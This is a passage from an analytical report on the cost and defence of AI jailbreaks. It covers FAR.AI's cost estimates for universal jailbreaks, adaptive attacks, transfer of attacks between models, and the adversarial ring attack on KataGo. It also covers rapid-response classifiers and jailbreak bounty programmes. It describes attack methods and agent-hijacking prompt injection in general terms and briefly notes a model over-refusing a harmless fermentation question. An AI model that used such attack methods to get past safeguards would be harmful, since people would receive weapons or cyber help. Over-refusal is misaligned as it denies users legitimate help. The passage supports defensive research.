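Biology was also the domain in which Google and SpaceXAI filtered most heavily. When the researchers sent the harmful requests with no jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, but less than 3% of those in any other domain. Grok's service blocked more than 80% for biology and under 10% for explosives, cyberattacks, and radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every request in all five domains. This suggests that safeguard classifiers stop jailbreaks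 nobody has found yet, but they can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked under 3% of the chemical requests and no jailbreak was universal there either.

A newer model isn't always safer. In four of the five domains, Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to about as many of the expert's universal jailbreaks as the older Grok 4.3, or more. The exception was biology, where the expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5.

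### How to put a price on a jailbreak

The $58 is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of combinations that worked. The random search on Grok cost about $3,650, or $3.65 per combination, and one combination in 16 worked.

Timm and colleagues point out that this calculation treats ten near-copies of one jailbreak as if they were ten different jailbreaks. They therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first success. This attacker screens each combination on eight requests and tests the promising ones on 103, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

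price per request × requests per combination × combinations per success × redundancy factor.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a request costs 10 cents and 20% of combinations pass the screen. The average combination then takes 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 requests, or $2.70. If one combination in 50 passes both tests, the first success costs $135 on average, before any correction for near-copies.

The redundancy factor depends on how many building blocks the successful jailbreaks share. Suppose there are ten equally good jailbreaks, and any two share half of their combined building blocks. The formula counts these as 10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8 distinct jailbreaks. The redundancy factor is then 10 / 1.8, or about 5.5, which raises the price from $135 to about $740. If the ten shared no building blocks, the factor would be 1 and the price would stay at $135.

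With this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini, leaving out biology. Cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest domain by simple division, at $24 per jailbreak found, but the most expensive of the four by this method. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies, or because they only just passed, since the method also gives less weight to borderline successes.

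The redundancy factor may not apply to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. If one random combination in 50 works, the attacker should expect to try about 50, whether or not the successful ones are similar. Similarity matters more to the defender, who may be able to block all ten similar jailbreaks by addressing the idea they share. So $58 is a reasonable estimate of the cost of finding a first jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, but Grok's 63 jailbreaks may exploit far fewer separate weaknesses.

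FAR.AI found no jailbreaks for two of the models, so it can't calculate their average price by dividing the cost of the search by the number found. But an unsuccessful search still limits how common jailbreaks can be. After 1,000 unsuccessful combinations, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to try more than 333 on average to find one that does. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing one combination gives a minimum for the average price, although a lucky attacker could pay less.

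The published minimum of $14,200 is probably too high for an attacker who screens combinations first. The researchers give the same minimum with and without screening, even though screening cut their estimates for Grok and Gemini by a factor of about 5 to 11. If nearly every combination failed the eight-request screen, their formula would give a minimum of only about $1,100. That is still higher than any of the estimates for Grok or Gemini, so the ranking holds. But because the minimum could be that low, the test doesn't establish FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varies by more than a hundredfold.

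### What a cheap search tells a defender

A developer can run the same search before release. The researchers compared the success rates of the random and expert-chosen combinations on Grok and Gemini across the five domains, ten pairs of rates in all. The weak points came out in almost the same order with both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The expert's combinations succeeded more often, but mainly where random search had already succeeded.

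A defender can therefore learn where experts using these building blocks will succeed without an expert's help. At FAR.AI's prices, testing 100 random combinations on Grok would have cost about $365, with a better than 99% chance of including a universal jailbreak. On Gemini, it would have cost about $500, with an 84% chance. The companies could easily have afforded to look for these failures before release.

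This doesn't apply to attackers who use other methods. Both searches used the same 67 building blocks, so the test resembles Böhme and Falk's comparison of attackers and defenders with the same fuzzer. The data are also limited to ten pairs of rates from two models.

A developer gains little from finding a jailbreak if it blocks only the exact wording. The researchers rewrote the jailbreaks they found in public sources because they expected developers to have blocked the widely shared versions. The underlying ideas often still worked on Grok and Gemini. The researchers recommend separate checks on the user's input, the model's reasoning and its answer, so that one check can catch a jailbreak that another misses.

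### Moving to the weakest model

Attackers who can choose between models pay the lowest price, which in this test was $58 for Grok. If SpaceXAI made Grok as hard to jailbreak as Claude, the lowest price would be $278, for Gemini, and it would stay there until Google made Gemini harder to jailbreak too.

Attackers can also choose models outside the test, so $58 may overstate what they have to spend. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave said that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended closed models. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. The first version of the leaderboard leaves out open-weight models while FAR.AI works out a fair standard for them.

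Attackers who choose an easier target might not have to settle for a much less capable model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, Davies (2025) reported that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

### Mistakes by the graders

FAR.AI's staff checked the automated graders by reading 600 answers. The graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. The real error rates may be somewhat higher, because reviewers rechecked only the answers where the graders and the first reader disagreed, which could clear the graders of apparent mistakes but couldn't reveal mistakes the first reader had also made.

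These misses make the 75% threshold much stricter. If the graders missed successes at random, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology they missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. Finding no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The threshold could still be reached, though, since 10 combinations passed it for biology on Grok 4.3.

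Grading errors are a less likely explanation for Claude's and GPT's good results. The staff read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers, and in the end judged none to be a successful jailbreak.

The graders checked how detailed the answers were but not whether they were correct. Jailbroken models sometimes give worse answers, and Gleave mentioned one study in which accuracy fell by up to 92%. More recent work by Anthropic researchers found almost no loss in newer models, so defenders can't count on jailbreaks making answers worse.

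### Attacks that adapt to the model's answers

FAR.AI tested only attacks written in advance. The researchers left out methods that adjust the attack after each refusal because these cost too much to run on so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

A separate test suggests how much this matters. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attacks on three Anthropic models, with 7,826 harmful requests covering subjects from fraud to child safety. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree. The success rates were:

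| Type of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One rewording, without seeing the model's answer | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Adaptive search succeeded about 50 times as often as the fixed disguises on Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times as often on Fable 5. Anyone who tested only the fixed disguises would have concluded that both models were almost impossible to jailbreak.

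These results are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks on the same two models. Franco counted a success whenever an attack worked on a single request, whereas FAR.AI required one jailbreak to work on three-quarters of a domain. Many of Franco's requests also covered subjects that developers guard less closely than weapons. Adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 on only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests.

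Running an adaptive search on thousands of requests is expensive, and Franco abandoned one type of adaptive attack on Fable 5.1 for that reason. Searching on a single request can be quick, since about half of the apparent successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. But the attacker may have to search again for each new request.

Attacks succeeded most often on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. Some of the difference may come from the attacker, because Franco used a different AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. The absolute rates also depend on how many judges had to agree that an attack succeeded. Across the two types of attack that all three models faced, the success rate on Fable 5 was 4.5% when one judge was enough, 2.7% when four had to agree, and 0.8% when all five did. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three under every rule.

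The security vendor Cisco found a similar gap when it attacked 15 closed models with single messages and then over several turns. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4. The rate fell on three Amazon models, so a single-message test doesn't always understate the risk.

Gleave nevertheless thinks defenders now have the advantage against this kind of misuse, after a decade of mostly believing the problem couldn't be solved. An attacker who wants detailed help has to keep the model cooperating through a long conversation without triggering any monitor, and models tend to reveal in their written reasoning that they are about to do something harmful. The argument seems good for closed models with several layers of monitoring, and FAR.AI's results support it. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where harmful requests look much like ordinary programming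 requests, and it doesn't apply to an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer.

### One jailbreak on several models

FAR.AI's totals show that the same jailbreaks often work on different developers' models. The researchers tried the same 500 expert-chosen combinations on Grok and Gemini. Of these, 385 were universal on one model and 231 on the other. These add up to 616, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. None of the 500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

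Jailbreaks for image generation can also transfer between models. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), researchers at the security company Mindgard got Grok to produce graphic sexual and violent pictures with a prompt that had worked on ChatGPT.

Attackers can therefore reuse what they learn on a weak model, but how well this works depends on the method. Gleave said that when a program optimises attacks using an open-weight model's internals, those attacks now transfer less well to closed models than they used to, because developers' training methods have diverged. Many of the most effective attacks in FAR.AI's test resembled tricking a gullible person, and attacks of this kind don't depend on a model's internals.

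Transfer also gives defenders a reason to share their findings with each other, since a weakness reported in Gemini may exist in Grok too.

### How developers replied, and what later tests found

FAR.AI sent the developers an uncensored version of its results before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer may treat it as its most urgent problem, while another replies that fixing a similar one is "not on our roadmap". In the second case, attackers have plenty of time to find the jailbreak themselves.

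Other testers have reached similar rankings. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its security index. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported the chance that a single attempt to get help with a weapon succeeds against newer models. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 49 tries for an even chance of success against the first model and 12 against the second. These figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, because succeeding once is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

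A model can also do well on such tests by refusing too much. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the service treated this as a biology question and switched to another Claude model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how often models answer harmless requests as well as how well they refuse harmful ones, including under common attacks.

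## Go-playing programs: an attack and the repairs that followed

When FAR.AI reports a jailbreak, the developer benefits only if the repair holds. Go is a good place to study whether repairs hold, because every game has a clear winner and researchers have recorded how much computing power each side used over several rounds of attack and repair.

David Wu released KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go mainly by playing against itself, in 2019. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players. Professionals and amateurs had used it for years to practise and analyse their games. Those years, and the millions of games KataGo played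 against itself, had given ample opportunity for an easy way to beat it to turn up.

### How the attack worked

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. This program played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo on any position and queried it in bulk, but they did not use its weights.

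Training the first attacking program took the equivalent of 20 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

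So they trained another attacker, this time against KataGo with the new rule. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimated was 14% of KataGo's training compute. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, the attacker won 96% of games against the repaired version and 97% against the original. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

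This attacker loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo often estimates its own chance of winning at more than 99% until one move before the capture.

People can learn the pattern too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time without computer help. Others have since used the same idea against several other leading Go programs. Exploiting a failure can therefore take much less effort than finding it, since only the first finder has to search for it.

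### Three repairs

Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these failures before, and they gave Wu records of the games. So the defenders found the failures first. From mid-December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacking program won only 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 at 32 visits.

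The researchers then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring had moved from a corner of the board to the middle of one side.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough repairs would last. They looked at later versions of KataGo, which had trained on attack positions for longer. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which they alternately trained an attacker and a defender. Finally, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause. They then trained new attackers against each one:

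| Repair | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
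| Nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking one back. Wu added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another ring attacker still beat the May version.

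The last column makes the attackers look more outmatched than they were. Almost all of KataGo's training was for playing Go well. It used about 15,600 GPU-days between May 2023 and May 2024, and only a few tenths of a percent of its games started from special positions such as these. If the share was 0.3%, the repair took roughly 50 GPU-days, while retraining the May 2023 attacker to beat the May 2024 version took about 290. The 467% is misleading in the other direction, because the program with the new network had a short training run and its attacker needed only about 400 GPU-days beyond the original attacker's training.

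The nine rounds were a more serious attempt, with 18% of the defender's training games played against the latest attacker. With some search, each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, but it usually lost to the next attacker. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. The final defender resisted the separate attacker much better with more search, losing only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But it had become weaker at ordinary Go, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

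Tseng and colleagues conclude that the repairs made attacks harder but not impossible, and that attackers seem to have the advantage in Go. They also found that blocking any one fixed attack takes little compute, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, the new attacks took more compute than an attack on the undefended program.

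Finding the ring failure first therefore protected KataGo against anyone who copied the original attack, but not against someone willing to search for a new one. The experiments favored the second kind of attacker by allowing any number of undetected games against a frozen copy. Someone attacking an open-weight model has the same advantage, but the developer of a closed model could interrupt the search.

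An amateur can defend against all of these rings by capturing the small group inside before the ring is captured. KataGo evidently learned to recognise particular rings without learning this general defence.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a network that combines the old design with transformer layers. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the original attacker won 24% of games against it, compared with 70% against a similar network without those layers. That is an improvement, but nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network. Wu's repair had done even better against the original attacker and still failed against a retrained one.

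KataGo moved to a transformer design in 2026. The Go analysis service AI Sensei, in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. But KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the ring attack beat it, so stronger ordinary play is weak evidence that the failure is gone.

### When both sides spend more

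Go programs differ from language models in many ways, so it matters whether the same thing happens with text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers that sort text into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. Developers use classifiers as safeguards, and successful attacks on them are easy to recognize. The researchers then used automated attacks to alter texts that a model had sorted correctly, searching for a change that would make it sort them incorrectly.

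Larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Giving the attacker more compute raised the success rate much more consistently.

To defend a model, the researchers attacked it, trained it on the altered texts and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of safety.

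To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of defensive training. Their trend lines have the form

attacker's compute = c × (defender's compute)^s,

where c and s depend on the model. If s is 1, the success rate stays at 2% when both sides double their spending. For every model they studied, s was below 1, so the attacker gained. With an invented value of 0.5, twice as much defensive training would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%, and a defender would need four times as much training to keep up with an attacker who doubled their budget.

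Larger models shifted the lines in the defender's favour. The researchers conclude that attackers gain when both sides spend more on a model of a given size, but that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing and the trend continues. Garfinkel and Dafoe also expected investment to help attackers first and defenders later, but because the flaws would run out.

Several conditions limit this conclusion. The strongest attack needed access to the model's internals. The only defence was retraining, while real services add separate safeguards, and more efficient retraining might change s. The attacker also had to search again for each text, whereas the defender trained only once. The value of s shows which side gains as budgets grow, but not which side uses more resources in total.

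The protection also had limits like those in Go. Training against a strong attack helped against a weaker one, and larger models kept most of their protection when the researchers changed the attack slightly, but no model reliably resisted an attack that had changed more.

### Repairing from a single example

Defenders seem to do much better against fixed jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some jailbreaks will always get through, and study how well a developer can repair the damage after seeing one. A language model writes up to 1,000 variations on the observed jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests, and the developer trains a safeguard classifier on these variations and on harmless messages.

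They tried this with six kinds of jailbreak on three language models. After the classifier had trained on one example of each kind, further jailbreaks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions that it had not seen succeeded 93.6% less often. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before.

Across both sets of jailbreaks, the average success rate was 12% when the classifier trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% when it also trained on all the variations. A filter that looks for telltale patterns in the text worked well on the same kinds of jailbreak but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions.

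The contrast with Go is smaller than it appears, because Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves and nobody searched for a jailbreak that would get past the new classifier. Wu's repair also stopped the attack it was designed for, and failed only when the attacker trained again. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns generally about tests in which the attacker doesn't adapt, because a capable attacker who knows about a defence will adjust to it.

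An attacker can also overcome a 93.6% reduction just by trying repeatedly. If altered versions worked half the time before the repair, they would work 3.2% of the time afterwards. An attacker who tried 21 of them would have about an even chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent.

Rapid response also requires the developer to notice the first jailbreak and act quickly, and it can't undo the harm already done. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable as the only defence where a single answer could do serious damage. It is more promising where an attacker needs many exchanges over a long period, because the developer may make the repair before the attacker has finished. OpenAI argues that this is true of serious cyberattacks.

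Later tests support the basic idea but also show its limits. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks from ten months of 2023. A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels kept the misses to about 0.3%, because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. This method fails on completely new kinds of jailbreak, and the researchers assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the classifier.

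In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a widely used safeguard classifier blocked 72% of plain harmful requests but only 12% to 50% of three kinds of jailbreak it had not been trained on. Attackers can also corrupt the repair process itself. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rapid Poison*, which tested the rapid-response method that Anthropic uses as one of its safeguards.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) did let attackers adapt to a finished safeguard for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The safeguard still reduced successful attacks in all six categories, but unevenly. The success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and the flow of data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the most difficult category.

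### When a repair covers the whole class

The rule about passing was the most complete repair in the Go experiments. The researchers knew exactly which action lost the game, so they could forbid it however the attacker brought it about. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, and the repaired program won about 46% of its games against the original. No single kind of move causes the ring failure, so Wu had to rely on training examples.

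The shop with the misread dates has a similar choice. It could train its model on hundreds of ways to write a date, which would cover more than the reported example, much like the variations in *Rapid Response*. Or it could take the purchase date from its own order records, and then it would no longer matter how a customer writes the date.

Some safeguards for AI agents follow the same principle by limiting what an input can do. *SpanGuard* (2026) protects agents against instructions an attacker has hidden in the material they read. It divides the material into blocks and checks whether each has the authority to give instructions. It remained highly resistant to two kinds of attack that adapted to it.

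Such a rule is harder to find for dangerous knowledge, because the same facts can be harmless in one answer and dangerous in another. Developers therefore rely on trained classifiers, such as the one Anthropic added after Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. A classifier covers a whole class of jailbreaks only if its training examples vary in the same ways as attackers' future attempts. The developer can check this by having testers mount new attacks on the repaired system and recording how much effort the next success takes.

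## Bounties and invited testers for Claude and GPT models

Developers can get outsiders to attack a model by offering a bounty, which pays whoever succeeds, or by inviting particular testers and giving them access that ordinary users don't have. Anthropic and OpenAI do both.

A bounty adds both hours of searching and people who search differently from the developer's own staff. Suppose a model has 100 jailbreaks, and each tester has the habits and skills to find only 10. A tester who has found all 10 would find no more in another year of work, while a second tester with unrelated habits would find nine new ones on average. Maillart and colleagues (2017) similarly found that the longer people in software bounties search the same program, the less likely they are to find another flaw, so new participants matter more than repeated effort by the old ones.

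A bounty also gives someone who finds a working jailbreak a reason to report it to the developer rather than post it online for attention or sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that a malicious finder may turn to the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report. Honest researchers also benefit from a clear invitation, because trying to get harmful answers out of a model normally breaks the developer's rules.

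### Anthropic's public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test its Constitutional Classifiers, safeguards that mainly block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The challenge had eight levels, and to pass each one a participant had to get Claude to answer a question about such weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a single universal jailbreak.

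HackerOne, the bounty company that ran the challenge with Anthropic, reported in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, more than the $30,000 in prizes it had announced.

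Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, or about 11 hours each, so the payout came to about $15 per hour. Professional testers at $100 an hour would have cost $370,000 for the same amount of time. Anthropic therefore got the testing cheaply, leaving out the cost of running the model and checking the answers, but nearly all the participants earned nothing.

One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a useful result but a poor estimate of how long the next would take. If finds come at random, a single success is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 660 to 146,000 hours per jailbreak. The participants also varied in skill, and an expert is much more likely than a beginner to find a jailbreak in a given hour.

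Even if 3,700 hours is about right, the protection it gives depends on how many people are searching. One attacker working 2,000 hours a year would need almost two years, while a thousand who shared what they learned would need less than four hours each. On a real service, though, they would risk losing their accounts.

### Anthropic's private bounties

Anthropic has mostly limited its other jailbreak bounties to people it selects. The top rewards have risen steadily, according to Anthropic's announcements and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*:

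| Anthropic programme | Top reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $15,000 | A new universal jailbreak for weapons or hacking |
| February 2025, open to everyone | $20,000 | One jailbreak that passes all eight levels |
| May 2025 | $25,000 | A universal jailbreak for weapons on unreleased classifiers |
| 2026 | $35,000 | A new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biology questions |

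In the May 2025 programme, Anthropic (2025) gave selected researchers access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with classifiers it had not yet deployed. Attackers had therefore not been able to look for jailbreaks that worked against these classifiers. The programme closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4.

That day, Anthropic also said it would accept reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people had seen on social media or other public sites. A developer can learn from such reports about failures that attackers found first and then shared.

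Anthropic described a newer version of its classifiers in January 2026, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none of their jailbreaks got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. The new classifiers may well be stronger, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of that, because the test was less than half as long as the public challenge. If universal jailbreaks were still turning up once every 3,700 hours on average, 1,700 hours of testing would find none 63% of the time.

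### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, paid for ordinary security flaws and excluded jailbreaks. Its public programmes have excluded them ever since, but it pays for some jailbreaks in private programmes.

The private programmes concern biology. OpenAI (2026) mentions campaigns for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A later one, for GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to all five of the company's biology questions. It lasted about three months, and applicants needed experience in security, biosecurity or attacking AI systems and had to sign a confidentiality agreement. No results from these campaigns appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether they ended because nobody succeeded or because time ran out.

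On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Much of it concerns AI agents. For example, a researcher can report web page text that takes control of a user's agent and makes it leak private information. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them.

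OpenAI's announcement sets a reliability threshold only for attacks that hijack an agent or steal data, which must work at least 50% of the time. The forum post criticises this threshold as much too high, but treats it as a rule for every report, even though it also quotes programme rules that allow for less reliable attacks with serious effects. The objection still has some force for hijacking, because an attack that works one time in ten would affect about 100 users if 1,000 agents read the page that contains it.

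OpenAI had rewarded only six reports at the time of the post. The post's count starts in July 2025, so it must include a period before the public launch. The average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum, so every reward in those months must have been $250.

The post suggests that OpenAI's systems may already be robust, that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI is interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. It treats the first explanation as the most likely. That judgment seems too generous to OpenAI, because the programme excludes the failures that outsiders find most often. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, since OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why.

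### Why Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks

Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products. Its programme covers problems such as agents taking harmful actions, leaks of users' data and theft of a model's parameters, but not jailbreaks. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, lists Meta's bounty as limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model. It lists no bounty for xAI. By August 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, had a bounty programme, but it excluded problems with the models themselves, which the company asked people to report by email.

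The refund failure from the beginning would probably earn nothing under any of these programmes, including OpenAI's, because the model only misreads dates and the shop loses money. Bounties therefore get more people to look for only a small part of the systematic failures a model can have.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A software flaw usually has a specific cause that a programmer can remove, whereas a jailbreak may reflect something general about how the model learned to respond. OpenAI gives a similar reason for leaving disallowed content out of its public bounty.

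Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can already block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments support this, although only against attackers who don't adapt to the repair. Google may be right that the general problem takes years to solve, but a developer can benefit from a report without solving it. OpenAI's $25,000 bounty for a biology jailbreak also counts against the argument, since OpenAI presumably expects to be able to do something about the jailbreak.

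Cost would be a better reason for Google to hesitate. FAR.AI's random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278 each. If Google had paid $25,000 for every one, FAR.AI could have spent about $5,000 and collected $450,000. A developer whose model is that easy to break should first run the cheap search itself, then offer rewards for jailbreaks the search misses. It could also pay only for the first jailbreak of each kind. For Claude Fable 5, FAR.AI estimated a cost of more than $14,000 per jailbreak, so a reward of $25,000 to $35,000 is closer to what the search might cost.

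### Disputes over secrecy, grading and pay

People who join the private bounties generally can't talk about what they find. Anthropic's terms prohibit them from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for its biology bounty covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

Some secrecy is justified because anyone who reads a working jailbreak for biological weapons can use it until the developer blocks it, and perhaps on other models after that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they object to agreements that never expire and that stop researchers from describing their work even in general terms after a fix. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company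 about its own flaws, especially when the company may not pay them.

The agreements can also prevent participants from telling other defenders about a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test worked on both Grok and Gemini, so a jailbreak found on one model is often worth reporting to another developer. The current terms don't make clear whether participants may do this, while attackers have no such restriction. This seems the strongest objection to the agreements, because one developer's secrecy leaves another developer's users exposed. A simple exception for private reports to affected companies would solve the problem. Anthropic already allows such reports in its unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

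Secrecy probably also deters some people from joining the bounties. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 programme, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News criticised it. One who was interested in the subject wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few comments don't show how many skilled people stay away, but if new participants matter most, losing them seriously weakens the bounties.

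A second dispute is about who decides whether a jailbreak counts. Developers grade submissions themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have reason to understate severity because it looks bad if an outsider finds a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria and an independent expert to hear appeals. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that companies dispute how serious its reports are.

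Small differences in the criteria matter a lot. A jailbreak that works on 85% of dangerous questions would pass FAR.AI's threshold of 75%. But with one attempt at each question, and assuming independent results, it would get through all five of OpenAI's questions only 44% of the time and all eight levels of Anthropic's challenge only 27% of the time. These odds improve if the rules allow repeated attempts. Publishing the exact questions would encourage people to look for tricks that work only on those, so developers could instead publish the standard for a good answer and keep the questions private.

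The complaint about low pay is partly right. UK AISI's experts have broken well-defended systems in about seven hours, and someone who could do that for a $25,000 prize would earn about $3,600 an hour. Most people can expect far less. For someone with a 1% chance of winning, the expected reward is $250, which is poor pay for more than a few hours of skilled work. Prizes that go only to complete successes therefore suit established experts better than the newcomers a bounty is supposed to attract. Anthropic reduced this problem in its public challenge by also paying the team whose jailbreak was only borderline universal. The forum post suggests going further and rewarding any reproducible failure that could do substantial harm.

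### 0DIN, a bounty with paying customers

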